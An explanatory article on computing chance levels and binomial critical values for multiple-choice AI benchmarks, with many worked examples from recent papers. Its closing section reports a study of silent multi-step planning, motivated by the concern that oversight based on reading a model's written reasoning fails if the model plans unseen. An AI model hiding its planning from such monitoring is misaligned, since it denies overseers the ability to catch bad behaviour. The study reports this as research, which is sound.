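# Chance levels and critical values for multiple-choice AI benchmarks

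## Why a score has to be compared with guessing

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, used to measure what a language model knows or can do. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the answer key. With four options per question, a model that has learned nothing relevant still picks the right one about a quarter of the time, and on a short test it can score well above that by luck.

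A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI models on 172 rheumatology questions from Spain's national entrance exam for specialist medical training. One of the models, Laya, got 38 right in Spanish (22.1%) and 43 in English (25.0%). Each question has four or five options, and random guessing gets 23.2% right on average, or about 40 questions. Laya did about as well as guessing, so its scores don't show that it knows any rheumatology. GPT-6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, got 171 right on the same exam.

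That 23.2% is the *guessing rate*, *g*, which is the expected accuracy of picking an option uniformly at random on every question. Many papers call it the chance level. When every question has *k* options, *g* is 1/*k*.

### How an answer becomes a mark

There are two common ways to get a choice from a language model. The more obvious is to let it write a reply. The prompt contains the question and the lettered options, the model responds (sometimes after pages of reasoning), and a program searches the reply for a letter and compares it with the answer key.

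The alternative is to skip the writing and look at probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. So a program can attach each option to the prompt in turn and work out how probable the model finds it. The score of an option is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

score(option) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

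The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer, even though the model never wrote anything.

The text the program attaches depends on the format. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, without the options, and the program scores the full text of each answer. In a hybrid format, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the program scores their full text.

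Full-text scoring puts long answers at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies in another probability below one. Suppose one option has five characters and is a single token with probability 0.02, while another has twenty characters and four tokens with probability 0.3 each. Their raw log scores are about −3.9 and −4.8, so the short option scores higher. Dividing each by its number of characters gives −0.78 and −0.24, so the long option scores higher. Evaluators usually correct for length in this way, by characters or by tokens, as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) explains. Qian and colleagues also test a different correction, which subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question, so that a phrase gains nothing from being common in general.

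Scoring by probability is common. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) takes the most probable of four options as the answer and gives 0.25 as the random baseline. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) notes that this method avoids having to extract a letter from free text and gives usable results for base models, which have learned only to continue text and may not answer a question when asked one. The method requires access to the probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks options by probability for models with public weights and uses written answers for closed models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot see.

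Both methods score each question as 1 or 0, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a confident correct answer. When the program ranks probabilities, one option always ranks highest, so the model cannot leave a question blank. A written reply may not contain a letter, and if the program marks such replies wrong, a model may score below the guessing rate merely because it did not follow the format.

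### How far luck can carry a guesser

Take a test of 20 questions with four options each. The guessing rate is 25%, so guessers average 5 correct. Few individual guessers score exactly 5, however. To find out how the scores spread, start with one particular pattern, say nine right answers followed by eleven wrong ones. Its probability is 0.25 multiplied by itself nine times, times 0.75 multiplied by itself eleven times. There are 167,960 different ways to place nine right answers among twenty questions, all with the same tiny probability, and together they come to 2.7%. The general formula is

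P(exactly *x* correct) = C(20, *x*) × 0.25^*x* × 0.75^(20 − *x*)

where C(20, *x*) counts the ways to choose which *x* questions are the right ones. This is the *binomial distribution*. It gives the following odds for guessers at or above the average:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Exactly this many | This many or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 20.2% | 58.5% |
| 6 | 30% | 16.9% | 38.3% |
| 7 | 35% | 11.2% | 21.4% |
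| 8 | 40% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| 9 | 45% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 11 | 55% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Suppose a model gets 8 right. The *null hypothesis*, the assumption being tested, is that its answers are unrelated to the correct ones. The *p-value* is the probability of scoring at least as high as the model did if the null hypothesis is true. The last column of the table shows this probability, which is 10.2%, or 0.102, for 8 correct answers.

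The evaluator should decide whether 0.102 is small enough before seeing any scores. The *significance level*, written α, is the probability of a false positive that the evaluator accepts in advance. A false positive here means crediting a pure guesser with some ability. A common choice for α is 0.05. The *critical value* is the smallest number of correct answers whose p-value is at most α. In the table, the critical value for an α of 0.05 is 9, because about one guesser in ten would get 8 or more right. A stricter α of 0.01 raises it to 11.

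A score of 9 has a p-value of 0.041, which means that a model that guesses has a 4.1% chance of scoring 9 or more. This is not the probability that a model scoring 9 was guessing, because the calculation assumes that it was. If a laboratory tests a hundred models that all guess, about four of them will score 9 or more, and the probability that those four were guessing is 100%.

The binomial distribution also assumes that each answer is an independent draw, and real models can violate this badly. Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, scored 435 very small models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark with four options. Independent guessers on a test of that length typically score about 19 questions above or below the average, but these models all scored within five questions of 24.2%. Each model's most probable letter was the same on every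 question, so its score depended only on how often that letter was correct.

### The average guess and the rare one

In the example, the guessing rate, which is the average score of guessers, is 25%, and the critical value, which guessers seldom reach, is 45%. People often use one where they need the other, and "above chance" could refer to either. A score of 7 out of 20 (35%) is ten percentage points above the guessing rate but below the critical value, and more than a fifth of guessers do as well or better.

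A score can be nearly twice the guessing rate and still be consistent with guessing. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models puzzles about rotating an object, with 60 possible final positions, so *g* is 1/60, or about 1.7%. Without their written reasoning, the models scored at most 3.0% at any puzzle length. Each length had 200 puzzles, so 3.0% is 6 correct, where a guesser averages 3.3, and the binomial formula gives a p-value of about 0.12. With its reasoning restored, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the shortest puzzles, which is clearly better than guessing.

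The opposite mistake is to treat a score below the critical value as proof that a model is only guessing. A model with a true accuracy of 35% does better than guessing, but on the 20-question test it would still get fewer than 9 correct about three times in four. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) reports 21.94% for the model Mathstral and 31.01% for a LLaMA model, and concludes that neither is significantly above random guessing. That wording is right because it leaves open whether a longer exam would have separated the LLaMA model from a guesser.

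### An older problem from brain-computer interfaces

Researchers on brain-computer interfaces faced this problem before language-model evaluators did. Their systems classify recordings of brain activity, for example by which of several movements a person is imagining, and the tests are short because a person has to sit through every trial. Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues (2008), in *Better than random?*, argued that the chance level of a two-class test is 50% with an interval around it, and that the interval's width depends on the number of trials.

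They found the limits of that interval by simulation. A program generated a list of true class labels, shuffled a second list of labels at random, counted the matches, and did this 10,000 times for tests with 2, 3, 4 and 8 classes. These are the upper limits they obtained at α = 0.05, with the theoretical average in the first row:

| Trials per class | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes | 8 classes |
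|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of guessers | 50.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 18.1% |
| 40 | 60.0% | 41.7% | 31.9% | 16.3% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 39.6% | 29.7% | 15.2% |
| 160 | 55.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 14.3% |

As a test gets longer, the average score from guessing stays the same, but the limit gets closer to it. Müller-Putz and colleagues checked two of their own group's earlier papers. In one, a subject had scored 32.6% on a four-class test with 72 trials per class, which is well above the 25% average but only one percentage point above the limit of 31.6% for α = 0.01.

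The paper calls the upper limit the "real level of chance", which can confuse a modern reader because it blurs the paper's own distinction between that limit and the average score from guessing. Guessing on a two-class test averages 50%, even when the upper limit is 70%. The paper's intervals also allow for unusually low scores, which raises the upper limit. In its worked example, 59 correct out of 100 on a two-class test falls between the limits of 40.39% and 59.61%, so the classifier does not differ significantly from a random one. If the test is only for scores too *high* for guessing, 59 has a p-value of 0.044 and reaches the critical value.

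Combrisson and Jerbi later published a table of such thresholds for brain-signal classifiers, and Trichelair and colleagues raised the issue of small test size for a language benchmark. Short tests are still in use. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) uses a two-option commonsense test with 100 items per language, and its Igbo scores change by up to 16 percentage points from one saved copy of a model to the next. On 100 two-option questions, the scores of two independent guessers typically differ by about 7 points, so luck alone could produce a 16-point change over a long series of copies.

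### Where scores near chance still occur

The leading models score far above guessing on older benchmarks. Several exceed 90% on MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and developers no longer report MMLU scores for recent ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. But comparing a score with guessing still matters in a few situations that researchers often face.

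Very small models can score close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Those that Biggs and colleagues trained, with 51 to 355 million parameters, averaged between 25.2% and 27.3% on HellaSwag, which tests how everyday descriptions continue. Larger models also score near chance early in training. Qian and colleagues point out that the probability of the correct answer can rise steadily during this period but earns no credit until it exceeds the probability of every other option.

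New tests can bring strong models back to near chance. On a four-option task about the order of video frames in *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), more than half the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30%, and humans scored 44%. Some low scores are by design. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) selected grammar questions that are difficult for current models, and most of the 53 models tested scored near chance.

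Models can also score close to chance when they have to answer without writing out their reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens barely beat random guessing on birth-year questions that take two steps of recall, though it answered the one-step version almost perfectly.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) gave models a test where guessing scores 50%. In languages with little training text, all the models scored between 60% and 69%. The best model scored about 99% in the best-resourced languages.

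A score near chance is sometimes the goal, as when developers remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) cut accuracy on four-option questions about cyberattacks from 43.10% to 26.47%, while the model's MMLU score fell by less than a point.

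## Working out the guessing rate

Guessing uniformly at random on questions with *k* options gives an average score of 1/*k*, even if the answer key is lopsided. Suppose D is correct on 70% of a four-option test, and A, B and C on 10% each. A random guesser still gets, on average, a quarter of the questions right for each correct letter, and so 25% overall.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, prove this for any key. For each letter, they multiply the probability that it is correct by the probability that the guesser picks it, and then add up the products:

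P(correct guess) = Σ P(letter is correct) × P(guesser picks letter) = Σ P(letter is correct) × 1/*k* = 1/*k*

The last step works because each question has exactly one correct letter, so the probabilities in the sum total 1. The proof assumes that the guesser picks each letter with equal probability, but the answer key can have any distribution of letters. A guesser who favours one letter can score above or below 1/*k*.

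### Questions with different numbers of options

Many tests mix questions with different numbers of options. If question *i* has *k*ᵢ options, a guesser gets it right with probability 1/*k*ᵢ, and the guessing rate is the average of these probabilities over all *n* questions:

*g* = (1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂ + … + 1/*k*ₙ) / *n*

When questions have different numbers of options, the guessing rate *g* is the average of each question's chance of being guessed correctly. If half the questions in a test have two options and half have ten, a guesser will on average get half of the first group and a tenth of the second right, so *g* is 30%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options gives too low a number. In this example the average is six, which would give 16.7%. The 23.2% for the Spanish rheumatology exam, which had four or five options per question, is correctly averaged over the questions' guessing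 rates.

The spread of guessers' scores changes too. The binomial distribution assumes the same probability of success on every question. When the probabilities differ, the number of correct guesses follows a *Poisson binomial distribution*, which allows each independent trial to have its own probability of success. Yauney and Mimno use it for a logic-puzzle task whose questions have between two and five possible answers.

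A program can compute this distribution by adding one question at a time. To have *x* correct answers after the next question, a guesser either had *x* already and misses, or had *x* − 1 and hits:

new P(*x*) = (1 − *p*) × old P(*x*) + *p* × old P(*x* − 1)

where *p* is the probability of guessing the new question correctly. For three questions with two, four and five options, the probabilities of getting 0, 1, 2 and 3 right come out at 30%, 47.5%, 20% and 2.5%.

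The variance, which measures the spread, is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over the questions. It is never larger than the variance of a binomial with the same average:

Poisson binomial variance = *n* *g*(1 − *g*) − Σ (*p*ᵢ − *g*)²

With 50 two-option and 50 ten-option questions, the binomial variance is 21 and the Poisson binomial variance is 17, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and the typical distance from the average) drops from 4.6 questions to 4.1. An evaluator who uses the ordinary binomial with the correct *g* is therefore slightly too strict about high scores, but using the wrong *g* is usually a bigger problem.

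### MMLU-Pro has fewer than ten options on some questions

Only 83% of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, have ten options, although people usually describe it as a ten-option test with a guessing rate of 10%. The average is 9.47 options, and the remaining questions have between three and nine, according to *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026). The number varies because of how the test was built. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *MMLU-Pro*, had GPT-4-Turbo add wrong options to four-option questions until there were ten. They then used another model to flag supposedly wrong options that were actually correct, and human experts removed them.

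These figures put *g* between 10.8% and 11.5%. For the overall average to be 9.47, the shorter questions must have about 6.9 options on average. The guessing rate is lowest, at 10.8%, if they all have six or seven options, and highest, at 11.5%, if they all have either three or nine. Dividing 1 by the average number of options gives 10.6%, which is below this range.

A difference of one percentage point matters on a test this long. If the guessing rate were 10%, a guesser would average 1,203 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 33. An evaluator who assumes that rate and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive would set the critical value at about 10.5%. The real average for guessers is at least 10.8%, so a guesser would pass more than 80% of the time. A public leaderboard also used 10% when it rescaled MMLU-Pro scores, as forum user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro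 doesn't make sense*.

One remedy is to drop the questions with fewer options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* does this and also removes duplicates, which leaves 9,417 questions with a guessing rate of exactly 10%. The other remedy is to keep every question and average 1/*k*ᵢ, which takes one line of code.

The guessing rate also applies to replies with no readable answer. Wang and colleagues' scoring program searches each reply for a letter in two ways, and if both fail, it picks an option at random. A model that never produced a readable answer would therefore score around 11% on MMLU-Pro.

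### Exams and repeated answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* computes the average guessing rate correctly. Its multiple-choice questions come from Tel Aviv University exams and vary in their number of options, and the mean of 1/*k*ᵢ is 28%. The small LLaMA model scored 31.01%, about three points above guessing. Using a rate of 25% would have put the margin at about six points.

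The study also asked each question five times and reported two scores for the larger models. One is the average over all repetitions. The other counts a question as correct if at least three of the five answers were right. A guesser who picks afresh each time has the same 28% on the first measure but does worse on the second. On a four-option question, the probability of at least three lucky hits in five is

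10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 10.4%

A model that repeats the same random guess five times still gets 25%, so the guessing rate for the majority measure depends on how consistent the guesser is. This doesn't affect the study's conclusion about GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, whose majority scores were 58% and 64%, but it could matter for a model that scores close to chance.

### Tests that mix formats

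Some tests combine multiple-choice questions with questions that ask for a number or a short text. The benchmark in *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (2025) has 420 four-option questions, on which a guesser averages 105 correct. It also has questions with free numerical answers. The study sets the guessing rate for these to zero because a random number will almost never match the correct answer. The guessing rate for the whole test is again the average over all questions, including those set to zero.

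The zeros are less safe when the format gives the answer away, as with a question that can only be answered yes or no. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, contains some of these. A personal blog post, *Humanity's Last Exam baseline*, puts its guessing rate at about 4.65%, using figures that came from the AI model Claude:

| Answer type | Questions | Assumed chance per guess | Expected correct |
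|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 590 | 16.25% | 95.9 |
| Yes or no | 38 | 50% | 19.0 |
| Single letter | 19 | 3.85% | 0.7 |
| Simple number | 557 | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| Fraction | 30 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| Other | 1,264 | 0% | 0.0 |

The expected total is 116 correct answers, which is indeed 4.65% of 2,500. (The counts add up to 2,498, but the difference is negligible.) More than four fifths of the total comes from the multiple-choice row, so the estimate depends heavily on the 16.25% rate, and the post does not list how many questions have each number of options. A simulation in the post, run on the real questions, gave 4.63%, but it finds the options by searching the text for patterns such as "A." and assumes five options when it finds none.

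The post argues from its estimate that a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score of 4.8% is no cause for alarm. That score is 120 correct answers, which is not unusual if guessers average 116. But if the multiple-choice questions had ten options each, guessers would average only 79 correct, with a standard deviation of about 8, and 120 would be far too many to explain by luck. The argument is plausible, but relying on it requires first counting the options on the 590 questions.

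Partial credit complicates the calculation further, because a guesser can earn part of a mark. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) works out the guessing rate for Vietnam's 2025 school-leaving exams, which are marked out of ten. In History, 24 four-option questions are worth a quarter of a point each, so a guesser earns 1.5 of the 6 points on average. Four more questions are worth a point each and consist of four true-or-false statements. A guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four statements right, but partly correct answers also earn credit, so the average is about 0.31 points per question. The expected total is 2.725 points, which gives a guessing rate of 27.25%. In Mathematics, the rate is 19.75% because a large part of the exam is not multiple-choice or true-or-false.

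### Questions with several correct options

In a select-all-that-apply question, any number of options may be correct, and the usual rule gives credit only for choosing every correct option and no others. With six options, there are 64 possible combinations of ticks and blanks. A guesser who tosses a coin for each option has a 1 in 64 (1.6%) chance of getting credit, whatever the correct combination is.

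Other ways of guessing do better, because answer keys do not use all combinations equally. The cybersecurity benchmark that Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) describe in *CyberSOCEval* has 588 questions about threat reports, with up to six options each. On 201 of them exactly one option is correct, and on 256 exactly two are. Treating every question as having six options, as the paper does, a guesser who always ticks one random option can only succeed on the 201, and there has a 1 in 6 chance:

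201/588 × 1/6 = 5.7%

A guesser who always ticks two options can succeed only on the 256 questions with two correct answers. Each has 15 possible pairs, so the expected score is 256/588 × 1/15 = 2.9%. A guesser who first picks the number of ticks at random gets 1.7%. Deason and colleagues give the range for guessers as 1.74% to 2.9%, which leaves out the best of these strategies, although their own calculation includes the counts needed to work it out. The models they tested scored between 43% and 53% on page images of the reports, so the error doesn't affect their conclusions.

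The guessing rate also depends on how the model guesses when evaluators split one question into several. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) turns each five-option question into five yes-or-no questions, one per option, and gives credit only if the model answers all five correctly. Guessing by coin toss succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, compared with 20% in the original format. But if only one of the five options is correct, a guesser who says yes a fifth of the time succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8.2%. The 3.1% figure is therefore too low for a model that has learned to say no more often than yes.

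### Guessers with a favourite answer

Language models that don't know the answer rarely pick letters uniformly. Many prefer a particular letter or position. If every question has the same number of options and the model's choices are otherwise unrelated to the key, its expected accuracy is

Σ (share of its answers at position *j*) × (share of correct answers at position *j*)

Suppose a model answers D on 70% of MMLU questions and each of the other letters on 10%. The correct answers on MMLU are 22.9% A, 24.7% B, 25.5% C and 26.9% D, according to *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). The model's expected score is 0.7 × 26.9% plus 0.1 × (22.9% + 24.7% + 25.5%), which is 26.1%.

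Moving more of its answers to D would raise this further, up to 26.9% for a model that always answers D. This maximum is the *constant-answer baseline*, the score from choosing the same letter or position every time, using whichever one is most often correct. When every question has *k* options, it cannot be lower than 1/*k*, and it equals 1/*k* only if the key is perfectly balanced. It also varies between parts of a benchmark. These are the scores that constant answers would earn on MMLU:

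| Subject area | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 21.4% | 23.8% | 25.9% | 28.9% |
| Social science | 21.7% | 23.4% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Humanities | 24.2% | 24.5% | 27.1% | 24.2% |
| Other | 23.8% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| All | 22.9% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 26.9% |

A uniform guesser would average 25% in every row. On MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, such a guesser has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 26.9%, but a program that always prints D reaches that score without reading the questions. The binomial test correctly rejects uniform guessing at that score, but this does not mean the model can work out any of the answers. MMLU-Pro has a similar imbalance. In the data from *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), the first position holds 11.3% of its correct answers and the eighth only 8.2%.

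Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, found models that scored at this level. They tested whether vision models group things as people do, using tasks where the model picks the odd one out of three items. Uniform guessing scores 1/3. The human choice was at positions 1, 2 and 3 in 31%, 34% and 35% of the 120 colour questions, and in 39%, 31% and 30% of the 500 object questions. The constant-answer baselines are therefore 0.35 for colour and 0.39 for objects, and they use these as the floor instead of 1/3.

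They report that several small models with public weights gave nearly the same position every time. The scores on the colour task fit this closely. SmolVLM-2B scored 0.308, SmolVLM-256M 0.342 and LLaVA-1.5-7B 0.350, which are exactly the scores for always answering 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A matching score doesn't prove that a model did this, because Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 0.308 and may have got there some other way. An evaluator has to check by counting how often the model chose each position.

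The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about a model. SmolVLM-256M scored 0.382 on the object task. That score has a p-value of about 0.01 against uniform guessing, so an evaluator using the common 0.05 level would conclude that the model had some ability to spot the odd object. But always answering 1 would have scored 0.39. None of the seven small models beat 0.39 on the object task, and only three beat 0.35 on the colour task.

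The constant-answer baseline can also be far above the guessing rate when one answer is much more common than the others. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) used an automatic search to improve the prompts and settings around Qwen3-14B on questions about ageing and longevity. Accuracy rose from 20.3% to 54.0% with one set-up and 54.5% with another, but the best constant answer scored 53.9%. On the questions about mortality, the model answered "Yes", the most common correct answer, about 95% and 98% of the time with the two set-ups, compared with 16% before the search. Most of the 34-point gain came from moving the model towards a constant answer. On a benchmark of financial sentiment, however, the set-ups found by the search beat the constant answer.

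Counting positions will not detect a model that picks up clues from the wording of the options, which needs a separate options-only baseline.

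## Computing the critical value

Once an evaluator knows the guessing rate *g* and the number of questions *n*, the critical value follows from the binomial distribution. If X is the number of questions a guesser gets right, then

P(X ≥ *c*) = Σ C(*n*, *x*) × *g*^*x* × (1 − *g*)^(*n* − *x*), summed over *x* from *c* to *n*

The critical value is the smallest *c* for which this probability is at most α. One way to find it is to add up the probabilities of individual scores, working down from a perfect score and stopping just before the total would exceed α. The last score added is the critical value, which is 9 for the earlier 20-question test at α = 0.05. The significance test is one-sided, so only high scores count as evidence against guessing.

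These are the exact critical values for tests of five lengths. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions and MMLU has 14,042 questions, all with four options.

| Questions | 2 options, α = 0.05 | 2 options, α = 0.001 | 4 options, α = 0.05 | 4 options, α = 0.001 | 10 options, α = 0.05 | 10 options, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 18 (90%) | 9 (45%) | 12 (60%) | 5 (25%) | 8 (40%) |
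| 100 | 59 (59%) | 66 (66%) | 33 (33%) | 40 (40%) | 16 (16%) | 21 (21%) |
| 198 | 112 (56.6%) | 122 (61.6%) | 61 (30.8%) | 70 (35.4%) | 28 (14.1%) | 35 (17.7%) |
| 1,000 | 527 (52.7%) | 550 (55.0%) | 274 (27.4%) | 294 (29.4%) | 117 (11.7%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| 14,042 | 7,119 (50.7%) | 7,205 (51.3%) | 3,596 (25.6%) | 3,671 (26.1%) | 1,464 (10.4%) | 1,516 (10.8%) |

Because scores are whole numbers, the real false-positive rate is usually a little below α. On GPQA Diamond, a guesser scores at least 61 with probability 3.8% and at least 60 with probability 5.3%, so no cutoff gives exactly 5%. When questions have different numbers of options, the evaluator sums the upper tail of the Poisson binomial distribution in the same way.

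Readers can quickly check a critical value if the paper reports the p-values on both sides of the threshold. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a test of language understanding in Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, does this. With 114 predictions and a guessing rate of 1/3, the smallest passing score is 47 (p = 0.047), and 46 gives p = 0.070.

### The normal approximation

Before computers, people approximated the binomial distribution with a bell curve, and the formula is still handy for rough work:

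*c* ≈ *n* *g* + *z* × √(*n* *g* (1 − *g*)) + 0.5, rounded up

Here *z* is 1.645 for α = 0.05 and 3.090 for α = 0.001. The 0.5 corrects for approximating whole-number scores with a smooth curve.

At α = 0.05 this formula reproduces every value in the table above. At α = 0.001 it is one too low in nine of the fifteen cases, including every test with ten options. This is because the binomial distribution has a longer right tail than a bell curve when *g* is below one half, so very high scores from guessing are more common than the formula implies. The error grows as α gets smaller. With 100 ten-option questions and α = 0.00001, the formula gives 24 and the exact answer is 26. A guesser scores 24 or more about four times as often as that α allows.

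On very short tests the p-values themselves can be badly wrong. Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill (2026), in *AgenticPosesRanker*, had an AI agent choose the best of several ways a drug molecule might sit in a protein. There were ten proteins, and random choice would succeed 7.7% of the time. The agent got five right. The exact binomial p-value is about 0.0005, which agrees with the "p < 0.001" that they report. A bell curve without the 0.5 adjustment gives about 0.0000003, nearly two thousand times smaller. (The agent did no better than the conventional scoring program, which also got five right, so beating random choice was a low bar here.)

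A related problem arises when an evaluator checks whether a confidence interval around the model's score includes *g*. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew true accuracies between 0 and 1, simulated many tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual bell-curve interval did so only 92.5% of the time.

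The interval is too narrow partly because it estimates the spread from the observed score. A model that gets 20 out of 20 has an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were known to be exactly 100%. The problem also affects scores nearer to chance. If a model gets 14 out of 20 on a true-or-false test, the bell-curve formula puts the one-sided 95% lower limit at 53%. This is above 50%, so the model appears to beat guessing, but the exact p-value is 0.058, which is not significant at α = 0.05.

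Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval is a standard formula that works much better on small samples. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, and after *S* correct answers out of *n* it takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*) distribution. Their advice conflicts with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends bell-curve standard errors for evaluations in general. Bowyer and colleagues agree that these work with thousands of questions, but argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough and that the better methods take almost no extra effort. That seems right, particularly since researchers often split large benchmarks by subject into small sets of questions. For a test against guessing, though, the evaluator already knows *g* and can use the exact binomial, so the disagreement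 only affects the interval reported next to the result.

### An off-by-one error in software

Most statistical packages have an inverse binomial function, which seems suited to finding a critical value. MATLAB's `binoinv` returns the smallest *x* for which the probability of *x* or fewer successes is at least a given value (MathWorks, *binoinv*). R's `qbinom` does the same (R Documentation, *Binomial*).

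For 100 four-option questions and α = 0.05, the quantile function evaluated at 0.95 returns 32. A guesser scores 32 or fewer with probability 95.5%, so the probability of *more than* 32 is 4.5%, but the probability of 32 *or more* is 6.9%. The function returns the score the model has to exceed, so the critical value is one higher, 33.

The remedy is to add one, as the code in *test binomial*, a set of checks for an R package, does when it computes a cutoff. Teaching code from Johns Hopkins Biostatistics deals with the same problem at the low end of the distribution. For 29 coin tosses, `qbinom` returns 9, but according to a comment in the code, 9 is too big and the lower critical value is 8.

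A widely used table has this error. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, wanted to stop neuroscientists from comparing brain-signal classifiers with the bare guessing rate. They trained classifiers on pure random noise and got accuracies of 70% or more on small two-class tests. To help others avoid being fooled, they published a table of the "minimal correct classification rate" needed for significance, computed with `binoinv`. Its entries are the scores to exceed. These are some of them, with the exact probabilities:

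| Trials and classes | α | Table entry | Chance that a guesser reaches it | Score actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials, 2 classes | 0.05 | 70% | 5.8% | 75% |
| 20 trials, 4 classes | 0.05 | 40% | 10.2% | 45% |
| 100 trials, 4 classes | 0.05 | 32% | 6.9% | 33% |
| 100 trials, 2 classes | 0.001 | 65% | 0.18% | 66% |

Crump Lab's *Binomial Test*, a statistics tutorial, uses the last of these as an example and gives the same probability, 0.001759. The error is always one question, so it hardly matters on long tests, but on 20 four-option questions it doubles the false-positive rate.

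The paper also gives inconsistent thresholds for a test with 40 trials and two classes at α = 0.001: 70.0% in the methods section, 75.0% in the table, and above 75% in the results section. A guesser gets 28 or more out of 40 (70%) with probability 0.83%, 30 or more (75%) with probability 0.111%, and 31 or more (77.5%) with probability 0.034%. The results section is therefore correct, the table is one trial too low, and the 70% figure is wrong whether accuracy must reach it or exceed it. A researcher who used 70% as the threshold would accept about eight times as many false positives as intended.

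### How strict to be

The choice of α = 0.05 is arbitrary. With a stricter α, fewer guessers pass, but more models with some real ability fail. *The Depth Ceiling*, published in April 2026, shows how much the choice of α can affect a conclusion.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) studied how many steps a language model can plan ahead without writing anything down. This matters for safety because developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, which works less well if the model can do complicated planning silently.

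Xu and colleagues use a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length run out from a centre. The model sees a shuffled list of the connections between randomly numbered points. Given the end point of one branch, it has to name the first point on the path there from the centre. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the whole path. With *k* branches this is effectively a *k*-option question, and the length of the branches (the depth) sets the number of planning steps. The researchers tested 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches at each depth. They trained each model on one depth at a time and gave feedback only on the final answer. They could not train GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they prompted it instead, with its hidden reasoning switched off.

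They credited a model with a given depth if it beat guessing at α = 0.00001 for at least one number of branches. With 100 ten-branch graphs, that takes 26 correct answers, or 0.178 on a chance-corrected scale where guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. These are the greatest depths they found:

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
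| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

Models that had learned to solve five-step problems could handle up to eight steps. Language models trained to write out the path solved twenty-step problems easily.

A strict α makes sense here because each model gets five attempts at every depth, one per number of branches, and needs to pass only once. At α = 0.05, a model that guesses could pass at least one of the five up to 23% of the time. The choice of α makes little difference for the fine-tuned models, because their scores are mostly near perfect or near zero. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B would have stopped at five steps even at α = 0.05.

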